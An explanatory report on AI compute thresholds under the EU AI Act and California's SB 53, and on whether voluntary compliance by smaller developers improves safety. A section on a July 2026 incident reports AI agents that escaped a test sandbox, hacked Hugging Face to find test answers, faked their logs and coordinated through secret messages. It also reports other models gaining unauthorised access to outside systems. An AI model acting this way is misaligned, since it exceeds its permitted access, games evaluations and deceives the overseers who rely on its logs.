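# What frontier AI safety rules mean for models far below the compute thresholds

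## How compute thresholds work and what voluntary compliance could achieve

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law or policy imposes extra duties on an AI model's developer. Computation is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The extra duties are often called frontier duties. They differ between laws, but a developer must typically evaluate its models for severe risks, publish a safety framework (a document saying which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them), protect the model's trained parameters from theft, and report serious incidents.

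Most companies that train models stay below the compute thresholds, many of them far below, and owe little or nothing under these rules. Some adopt the frontier duties without being legally required to, which is called voluntary compliance. It is unclear whether this protects anybody, since a company with a weak model can satisfy many frontier duties without changing much of what it does.

### Counting the operations

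Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is the number it can perform per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that pace, a single chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 operations.

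For a language model, a standard estimate needs only two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments that make up the text). D counts repeats, so a model that reads 61 billion tokens 164 times has trained on about 10 trillion. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter, takes about four more. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. It overestimates compute for models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, if P is the full count.

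The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) includes several worked examples based on unnamed models. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Of the two, only the smaller model crosses the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. By the same arithmetic, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 170 trillion.

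Where the formula does not fit, a developer can estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. One example in the guidelines is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours. If each chip had a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second and achieved half of it, the total is about 10^23 operations. The Commission accepts either method and tolerates an error of 30%. That hardly matters when the thresholds are a factor of ten or more apart, but it could matter a good deal to a developer whose estimate falls just under one.

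### The main thresholds and their status

Five compute thresholds come up often. Two of them are in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on entering office. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, describes the order as the first working example of a compute threshold.

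| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it brings | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, as an indication | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | In force |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25, as a presumption | Frontier duties | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident-reporting duties | In force |
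| US Executive Order 14110, all models | 10^26 | Notice to the government, reports on security and test results | Rescinded |
| US Executive Order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 | The same | Rescinded |

Both European compute thresholds have exceptions. A system that only transcribes speech falls outside the general-purpose rules even at 10^24, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can fall inside them. For the upper threshold, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a provider whose model passes 10^25 may argue that it lacks the abilities of the most advanced models, and that the Commission may designate a model below 10^25 if its abilities or impact match theirs. A sub-threshold developer in Europe, meaning one with no model above 10^25, could therefore still face the rules for the most advanced models.

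The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation. France and Germany have pressed it to raise the threshold to spare local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). By April 2026 it had still not committed itself, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, deals mainly with other matters, such as delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems. A week after it took effect, the Commission gained enforcement powers that let it evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block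 market access*).

In the United States, rulemaking has shifted to the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The future of these laws is uncertain. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that the targets of a federal Justice Department task force include California's laws.

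### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators worry about harm, which a count of computing operations measures only very indirectly. They use the count anyway, mostly for practical reasons.

Regulators can use training compute to identify which models deserve a close look before they are built, when their abilities can't yet be tested. A large training run costs millions of dollars, and the developer plans it in detail beforehand. Heim and Koessler point out that precautions can therefore start when training does, which matters for protection against theft, for example. Outsiders can also check the figure, since a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can confirm the total without seeing the customer's data or designs. Developers have little reason to cut compute just to stay under a threshold, because with a given training method they would get a worse model,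 whereas they can get a low score on an ability test by training the model to underperform on it.

Compute thresholds would be of little use if compute were unrelated to danger. Researchers have observed that models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, a pattern they call scaling laws. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage when people misuse them or when they malfunction.

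The last reason is cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million, and for a 10^26 run about $70 million. These figures rest on a rather optimistic assumption about chip rental and leave out salaries and earlier experiments. At these costs, a high threshold does not affect universities and start-ups for now. But the computation a dollar buys from AI chips has doubled about every two years, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover developers with less money.

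Compute correlates with prediction error, error with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can absorb an attack. They conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter. Crossing it should trigger inexpensive duties, chiefly notifying the government and testing the model. Expensive safeguards should be required only if the tests show that the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of measured ability that calls for stronger protection. A company that shows its model is harmless should be free to drop the precautions.

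Regulators use filters like this elsewhere. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a risk assessment from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a platform doesn't become dangerous at exactly that number. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take much the same view of thresholds in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested before SB 53 became law. They describe thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want lawmakers to be able to change the measure itself as well as the number.

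If a threshold is only a filter, a model below it has passed no safety test, because the law never required one. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and they deliberately leave many harms to other rules. Copyright and privacy problems arise at any amount of compute. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, so Heim and Koessler would regulate the use.

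### Weak models and efficient models

A developer can fall below a compute threshold either because its model is weak or because it trained a strong model with little compute, and the FLOP count does not show which.

Better algorithms are one source of the second kind. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that they contribute as much as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, an ability that required 10^26 FLOP would require 10^25 after about 3.3 doublings, or two and a half years. A developer could therefore improve its models every year without increasing its training compute or crossing the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite further gains, equivalent to 5 to 20 times the training compute, from enhancements made after the main training run. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) usually takes only about 1% of the compute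 used in the original run. Developers can also get better answers by using more inference compute, the computation used to run a finished model, which doesn't add to the training total.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Commission's guidelines don't count the compute used to train the stronger "parent" model, but they do count the compute used to generate private training data, including samples the developer later discards. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count the parent's training when the developer paid for it, because otherwise a company could move most of a project's compute into an exempt category. The paper warns of "creative compliance", in which a developer follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. However, it exempts resources that a developer gets free from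 others, so even this stricter count would leave out the parent's training when a small company distils somebody else's open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler responded to worries about efficiency by arguing that the models with the most compute should stay ahead, because techniques that improve small models generally improve large ones too, and some work better at scale. This is a good argument about which models will be most capable, but it is less convincing about harm, which may depend on a fixed level of ability. If a model can find exploitable flaws in a hospital's software, the existence of better models doesn't help the hospital unless it uses one to find the flaws first. Heim and Koessler allow for this, since they expect society to adapt to a given level of ability over time, but it is uncertain whether society will adapt within thirty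 months. The Chinese company DeepSeek has become the usual example of how fast efficiency can improve.

Voluntary compliance is much more useful for a strong, efficient model than for a weak one. For example, a dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, such as through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Testing a strong model might reveal a dangerous ability that the law would have missed, but testing a weak one will nearly always confirm that the ability is absent. The first such confirmation still has some value, since nobody knows for certain which sort of model it is until someone runs the test, but repeating the test on a tenth similar model adds very little. Even then, a clean result is never proof because, as Heim and Koessler note, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability and easy for testers to overlook one.

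### Safety or legitimacy

A company that voluntarily takes on the frontier duties may make its models less likely to hurt people, or it may do little more than make itself look responsible, which helps it with customers, investors and officials.

Motive does not settle which reading is right. Heim and Koessler observe that Executive Order 14110 never required companies to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, only to report the results of any such tests. The expectation was that companies would run them "in order to not appear irresponsible to the regulator". Disclosure rules rely on this concern for reputation. A company that volunteers purely for show may still end up with a better-tested model, and a sincere one may spend its small safety budget on the wrong danger. Casper and colleagues mention the prevalence of "safetywashing", roughly presenting ordinary capabilities work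 as safety work, as one reason the two can be hard to separate. They propose requiring developers to justify in writing, in a form an auditor can check, any claim that an activity only reduces risk.

It makes more sense to look at effects. The safety reading holds to the extent that a voluntary commitment passes four tests:

1. The rule changes what the developer does. The comparison is with what the company would have done anyway. If it writes down its existing routine and calls the document a safety framework, readers learn something about the routine, but no model is any safer yet.
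2. The change addresses a harm that this model can cause. Guarding the parameters of an open-weight model against theft achieves nothing once the company has posted them for download. Biological-weapon tests do little for a small model whose realistic misuse is writing scam messages.
3. Outsiders can check it. Someone who does not work for the company needs enough access to find out whether it did what it promised.
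4. Breaking the promise costs something, whether in fines, lawsuits, lost contracts or a reputation the company needs.

Volunteers are likely to have most trouble with the third and fourth. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify what they say. A company below the threshold can copy the practices, but no official has the job of checking its framework. It could pay for an audit instead. Moses describes a new California law, SB 813, that creates a voluntary tier of government-credentialed auditors. If someone later sues the company over harm from its AI, an audit under that law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. That gives a small developer a reason to get an audit, although nothing obliges it to. The state has until May 2027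 to decide what qualifies an auditor.

The American Enterprise Institute argues for mandated transparency because a legal duty makes a developer's safety commitment enforceable. Voluntary commitments are weaker, but some can still be enforced. Consumer-protection law in many countries forbids misleading claims, and a large customer can write a safety commitment into a contract and sue if the developer breaks it. A statement on a website that no customer relied on is about the weakest kind of commitment.

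### Costly signals

Outsiders rarely see a company's intentions, so they read its actions as signals. The economist Michael Spence explained the logic in 1973 with the example of job applicants who prove their ability through education. An action tells you about a person's type only if the other type would not find it worth copying, and economists call such an action a costly signal.

The condition is simple to write for a safety promise. Let B be what a company gains when people believe it is responsible, and c what it costs to keep the promise. A sincere company will make the promise if B is larger than c. An insincere company makes the promise and ignores it. It saves c, but runs a probability p that somebody catches it, in which case it loses F. It stays away only if p × F is larger than B. The promise separates the two kinds of company when

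c < B < p × F

A company whose model is far too weak to help with a biological weapon might promise to withhold any model that could. Keeping the promise requires almost no sacrifice, so c is close to zero. The company also cannot break the promise with such a weak model, so p is zero. Sincere and insincere companies will both sign, so an observer learns nothing from the signature. The same is true of any duty that a weak model meets automatically, however serious it sounds.

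Spending money does not by itself distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones. If an impressive evaluation report costs €300,000 and brings in €2 million of business, both kinds of company will buy one. A cost that falls on the insincere does separate them, and it depends on p, the chance of discovery, and F, the penalty, which are the third and fourth tests in another form. If checks are rare, penalties have to be large. With €2 million at stake and a one-in-ten chance of discovery, F must exceed €20 million to make cheating unprofitable. The maximum EU fine for a small company, €15 million, would be too low, and it does not apply to a frontier duty that the company took on voluntarily.

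Signalling theory explains how a company can show good faith, but a measure that shows good faith doesn't necessarily improve safety. A company could prove its sincerity by hiring expensive auditors to test a spelling checker for nuclear expertise, without making anyone safer. Conversely, an address where users can report dangerous outputs costs too little to prove anything about the company that sets it up, but the reports may still help the company fix its model.

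### Practice before the line

Voluntary compliance that serves only as a signal at first can still improve safety later. To publish a framework, a company has to decide who is responsible for it. To run evaluations, it has to hire or train people who can run them. If those people and routines are still in place when the company builds a stronger model, they can help make that model safer.

Growing companies have a practical reason to comply early. Heim and Koessler report that the compute behind notable models has risen about fourfold a year since 2010. A developer at 10^24 FLOP growing at that rate would pass 10^25 in about twenty months and 10^26 in about forty. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the European threshold or learning that it will, and the duties to evaluate, secure and report apply as soon as the model meets the threshold. Two weeks is too short to build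 an evaluation team. In its guidelines, the Commission promises "particular consideration" to providers who had not released a systemic-risk model before August 2025, which acknowledges that complying for the first time is hard. Drawing on the early internet, Bommasani and colleagues argue that early choices about a technology tend to persist, and that safety is easier to include at the start than to add later.

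Voluntary compliance can also build bad habits. A company that spends three years filling in templates about dangers its models do not have may learn little beyond how to fill in templates. Its staff may also come to expect every test to pass, which would prepare them badly for the first model that might fail one. A trial run in which engineers try hard to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, and managers decide in advance what result would delay its release, gives them practice in the judgement they will need for a stronger model.

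The argument for complying early as preparation also assumes that the developer's models will grow. A developer that intends to keep making small, specialised models will never reach the threshold, so voluntary compliance is worthwhile only if it helps with the models the company already has.

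## California's SB 53 and the frontier models below its line

In late September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have been the first American law on the safety of advanced AI. State senator Scott Wiener had aimed the bill at models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Newsom objected to that scope, warning in his veto message that a law focused on "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

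The worry is reasonable, because a hospital that hears that California regulates dangerous AI may assume the state has looked at the model it is about to buy, when no official has, because the model was cheap to train. But that is at least as good a reason for a wider law as for a veto, which left the expensive models unregulated too. Other critics thought there was nothing to regulate yet. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

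According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required the developers it covered to have safety protocols before training began, a way to shut a model down completely, and a yearly independent audit. They would have had 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties for a first violation could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost, or $10 million at the bill's $100 million minimum.

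Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement and relied mainly on disclosure. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the test of the model's cost with a test of the developer's revenue. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore also applies to SB 53.

### Who owes what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model learns from broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

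| Duty under SB 53 | No model above 10^26 | Model above 10^26, revenue up to $500 million | Model above 10^26, revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | None | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly |
| Report with each new frontier model | None | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | Also summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them |
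| Critical safety incidents | None | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | None | None | Send the state a summary, normally every three months |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | No rule | Forbidden | Forbidden, as are false statements about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No rule | No retaliation against safety staff | Also an anonymous internal channel |
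| Maximum civil penalty | None | None | $1 million per violation |

Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A model that helps thousands of fraudsters steal a few hundred dollars each would not meet this definition.

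Companies in the middle column have duties but face no civil penalty, because the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. An employee could still sue one of these companies for retaliation.

A company in the first column that wants to comply voluntarily gets little help from SB 53. The law encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, but it has no such provision for a company that has never trained a frontier model. That company can use the public reporting channel, but the Governor's Office of Emergency Services must review only frontier developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's. If the company publishes a safety framework that misdescribes what it does, it does not violate SB 53, although consumer-protection law might apply.

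The whistleblower rules are the only part of the law imposing a duty that extends to models below the 10^26 threshold. They refer to foundation models of any size, so once a company has trained one frontier model, its safety staff may also report catastrophic risks from its smaller models.

### Why smaller firms escaped

The Legislature exempted small developers from SB 53 because, according to the bill's opening findings, it wanted to learn about serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The exemption rests on a guess about timing, since the Legislature also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

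Legislators also excluded smaller models to get the bill passed. An earlier version covered some foundation models below the compute threshold and set the revenue test at $100 million. Amendments in September 2025 removed the smaller models and raised the revenue test to $500 million. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators that month, says the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the bill. The bill's opponents included two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress.

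The same amendments made the threshold harder to move. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. Now the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and sends recommendations to the Legislature, which would have to pass a new law to adopt them. The department took public comments until June 2026, and its first review is due by 1 January 2027.

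The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training begins that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that coverage. Compute meets both criteria in principle, which is largely why regulators chose it. But SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much compute they used, so the public usually cannot tell which models the law covers.

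### Fine-tuning another company's model

Many companies fine-tune a downloaded open-weight model instead of training one from scratch. Suppose the original model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and a company adds another 2 × 10^24, the typical 1%. The company's own training is a fiftieth of California's threshold, but the combined total is about twice the threshold. The company becomes a frontier developer only if the original model's compute counts toward its total.

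SB 53's wording supports both answers. Its definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used for the original training run plus any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which suggests the total carries over. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", and the company in the example used very little.

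Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the law seems to count a base model's training compute toward the total for a model fine-tuned from it, but sees problems whether or not it does. If that compute counts, a company may be unable to tell whether the law covers it. Alibaba, for example, did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen, its family of open-weight models. Airbnb uses Qwen extensively, and could become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned a large enough version for customer service. If the base model's compute does not count, a company could build a product on one of the strongest open-weight models and have no obligations under the law.

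The revenue test adds to the problems with inheritance, because the most duties would fall on large companies whose main business is not building AI. A start-up that inherited the compute would only have to provide a short report with each model and notice of serious incidents, and the Attorney General could not fine it under SB 53 for failing to do so. Airbnb would have the full set of duties if its revenue exceeded $500 million.

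Curl would count the combined compute but apply the law only to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exempt Airbnb, but it would also replace a numerical test with a judgement about what kind of business a company is, and the Department of Technology is supposed to prefer definitions that are simple to apply.

SB 1047 addressed this question directly. *SB 1047*, an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version of the bill that covered someone who fine-tuned a covered model only if the fine-tuning itself took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The company in the example would have used one-fifteenth of that. Another version, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, added a $10 million cost threshold for the fine-tuning. SB 53 has no equivalent to these rules, either of which would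 have let a company work out its position from its own records.

Distillation raises a similar difficulty. A developer might train a "teacher" model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, keep it in-house, and sell a "student" trained on the teacher's outputs with 3 × 10^25. Training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer, and if its revenue is large enough, its safety framework must cover how it uses the teacher internally. But the student is below 10^26, so the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it releases the student, unless officials decide to count the teacher's compute toward the student's total. Curl suggests they may need to, because a student can rival its teacher. Tracing that compute would be hard when someone else owns the teacher.

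### Claude models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated how much compute the company needs. He said Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI ability, and that several had taken considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on those algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

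The figure includes training after the main run, such as reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum post that cites a follow-up from McCandlish. SB 53 counts those later stages too, so if the figure had excluded them, some of the models might actually have been above the threshold.

McCandlish did not name the models or give a figure for any of them, and "most" could mean six in ten or nine in ten. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that several versions of Claude Opus are below 10^26 and that the larger Mythos and Fable models may be above it. He had earlier estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26, but lowered that figure after McCandlish's statement. If a close observer can be wrong by a factor of three or more, outsiders cannot reliably work out which models SB 53 covers.

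Developers normally keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that disclosure has a drawback for Anthropic. It also helps the company by showing customers and investors that it gets more out of its chips than they had thought. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but he did not claim to know their figures.

Training one model with more than 10^26 FLOP is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53. It keeps that status even if it later trains smaller models, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a model above the threshold. The main duties, however, apply model by model. When Anthropic releases a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, SB 53 does not require a transparency report, so anything the company publishes about that model's risks is voluntary under the law. If the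 model causes a serious incident, the law encourages but does not require Anthropic to report it.

Some of the exempt models now come from one of the leading developers and are at the frontier, although the Legislature had expected them to come from "smaller companies behind the frontier". Voluntary testing can reveal the most about these strong, efficient models. Any assessment of voluntary compliance below 10^26 should therefore consider what it does for them, as well as for start-ups with weak models.

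McCandlish concluded that regulators should consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, not just the size of a single training run. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also proposed lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test of scope

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside. They used it to get out, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test answers. They carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Assembly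 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law had been in force for half a year, and the hack looked like just the kind of event it was meant to disclose. People have since given different reasons why the hack did not meet the threshold.

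KQED points to the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a frontier model's weights, a death or injury after a developer loses control of one, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

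SB 53's exclusion for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" applies only to the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. To count as an incident, the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) goes through these conditions one at a time. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply.

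In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, so they left the question of deception open. An outside investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research supplied evidence in late August, two weeks after Snow spoke. According to Mission Local, the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. The incident must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena doubt that a break-in with limited financial damage and no injuries meets it. They also criticise the rule's design, because officials often need a report before they can judge how much risk an event reveals. New York and Illinois define the term identically, so all three states have the same gap.

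According to IT之家, McCandlish instead says the incident fell outside the rules because they rely on the 10^26 threshold alone. He could be right. SB 53 requires incident reports only for frontier models, so if both of OpenAI's models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the company had no duty to report the incident, however serious it was. But neither the hearing paper nor the legal analysis by Arnold and Llerena gives the models' training compute.

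The incident definition alone seems enough to explain why there was no report. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law does not aim to have AI companies report every security breach, which is a comment about the type of incident. The compute threshold could also be a reason, but the two explanations call for different fixes. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have produced a report if the event did not count as a critical safety incident. A broader definition would have produced one only if at least one of the models exceeded 10^26. To be sure that a similar case is reported, the Legislature would have to change both the threshold and the definition.

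Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. But its threshold was also 10^26 operations, so it would have had the same difficulty with a model trained with less compute. Its yearly audits might still have helped by giving an outsider a reason to examine OpenAI's sandbox before the breach.

### What companies did without a duty

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI then connected the attack to its own test and on 21 July published an account that Arnold and Llerena describe as voluntary. The public, the Legislature and the state's emergency officials learned a great deal from that account that they would not have learned through SB 53. Even a mandatory report under the law needs little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, and the state keeps it confidential.

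It is harder to say how much of this OpenAI would have disclosed if nobody had noticed the attack. By 21 July the victim had gone public, and OpenAI risked someone else tracing the attack to it. Its disclosure a day earlier is better evidence of good faith, because KQED mentions no outside announcement that forced it. That disclosure concerned another unreleased model, which had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. But Reuters reported in September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not made public.

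OpenAI's voluntary disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet through a badly configured test environment and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. It published the results on 30 July, and Meta later disclosed incidents as well. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these incidents. Anthropic's review is an example of voluntary action that changed what a company did, since without it the three organisations might never have known about the access.

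Outside checking was weaker. OpenAI voluntarily let METR and Redwood Research investigate, and their findings were unflattering to the company. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, so outsiders had to rely on the company's own account of these.

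Disclosing an incident can also leave a company worse off than keeping quiet. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a voluntary system, firms that share information attract more scrutiny than firms that don't. After OpenAI gave its account, the Attorney General opened an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. Another developer might conclude that it is safer to say nothing, particularly if no victim of its incident can trace the attack. A small developer has a stronger incentive to stay quiet, because it has fewer lawyers and less reason to expect that anyone is looking. A legal duty to report would remove the disadvantage of disclosing, because less cooperative firms would have to report too.

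OpenAI opposed SB 53, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, but has since asked for stricter rules. On 22 August, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company thinks SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". The request has almost no consequences for OpenAI unless the Legislature agrees, and stricter rules would then bind its competitors too. Still, it removes one obstacle to amending SB 53, since industry opposition narrowed the bill in 2025.

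### The November 2026 recommendations

Newsom responded to the summer's incidents with an executive order on 18 September 2026, two years after his veto. The order directed state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency then prepared a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. Newsom released the report on 18 November.

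The summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls for the state to set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". This recommendation matters most for developers below 10^26 because it would end their complete exemption under SB 53. It also answers Newsom's 2024 complaint that a rule covering only some developers can mislead people about the rest.

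The summary is less definite about who would need independent testing. In one place it would require "companies" to undergo testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, but elsewhere it refers to independent oversight for "powerful AI models". The difference is large for a small firm, because baseline standards could be as light as a contact address and an honest description of the model, while hiring outside testers at every stage could cost more than the training. If the Legislature applied the testing rule to everyone, it would impose on smaller companies the burden it set out to avoid in 2025.

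The summary does not mention a compute threshold, either as the reason the law missed the Hugging Face breach or as something to lower. It recommends wider incident reporting, which would address the narrow definition identified by KQED and by Arnold and Llerena. It also proposes giving the state power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and to cap AI systems that design their own successors. The shutdown power is the "kill switch" in the headline of CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The bill that Newsom vetoed included both outside audits and a means of shutting models down.

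None of this is law yet. A week before the report came out, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still had to decide, among other things, which companies the rules should cover. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Department of Technology's first review of the definitions is due at about the same time. Legislators may then have one set of advice on where to put the threshold for frontier duties, and another under which every developer would have some duties regardless of the threshold.

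## The EU AI Act and the small companies that signed its code of practice

The European Union already has a tiered system like the one California is considering, with some duties for ordinary developers and more for developers of the most advanced models. Under the AI Act, a company must document its model and respect copyright once training passes about 10^23 FLOP, and the frontier duties normally begin above 10^25. Roughly fifteen companies that probably have no model above 10^25 have signed the Act's voluntary code of practice. They offer a natural test of voluntary compliance, but a limited one, because most of the code's requirements for them are compulsory anyway.

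### What developers owe at each step

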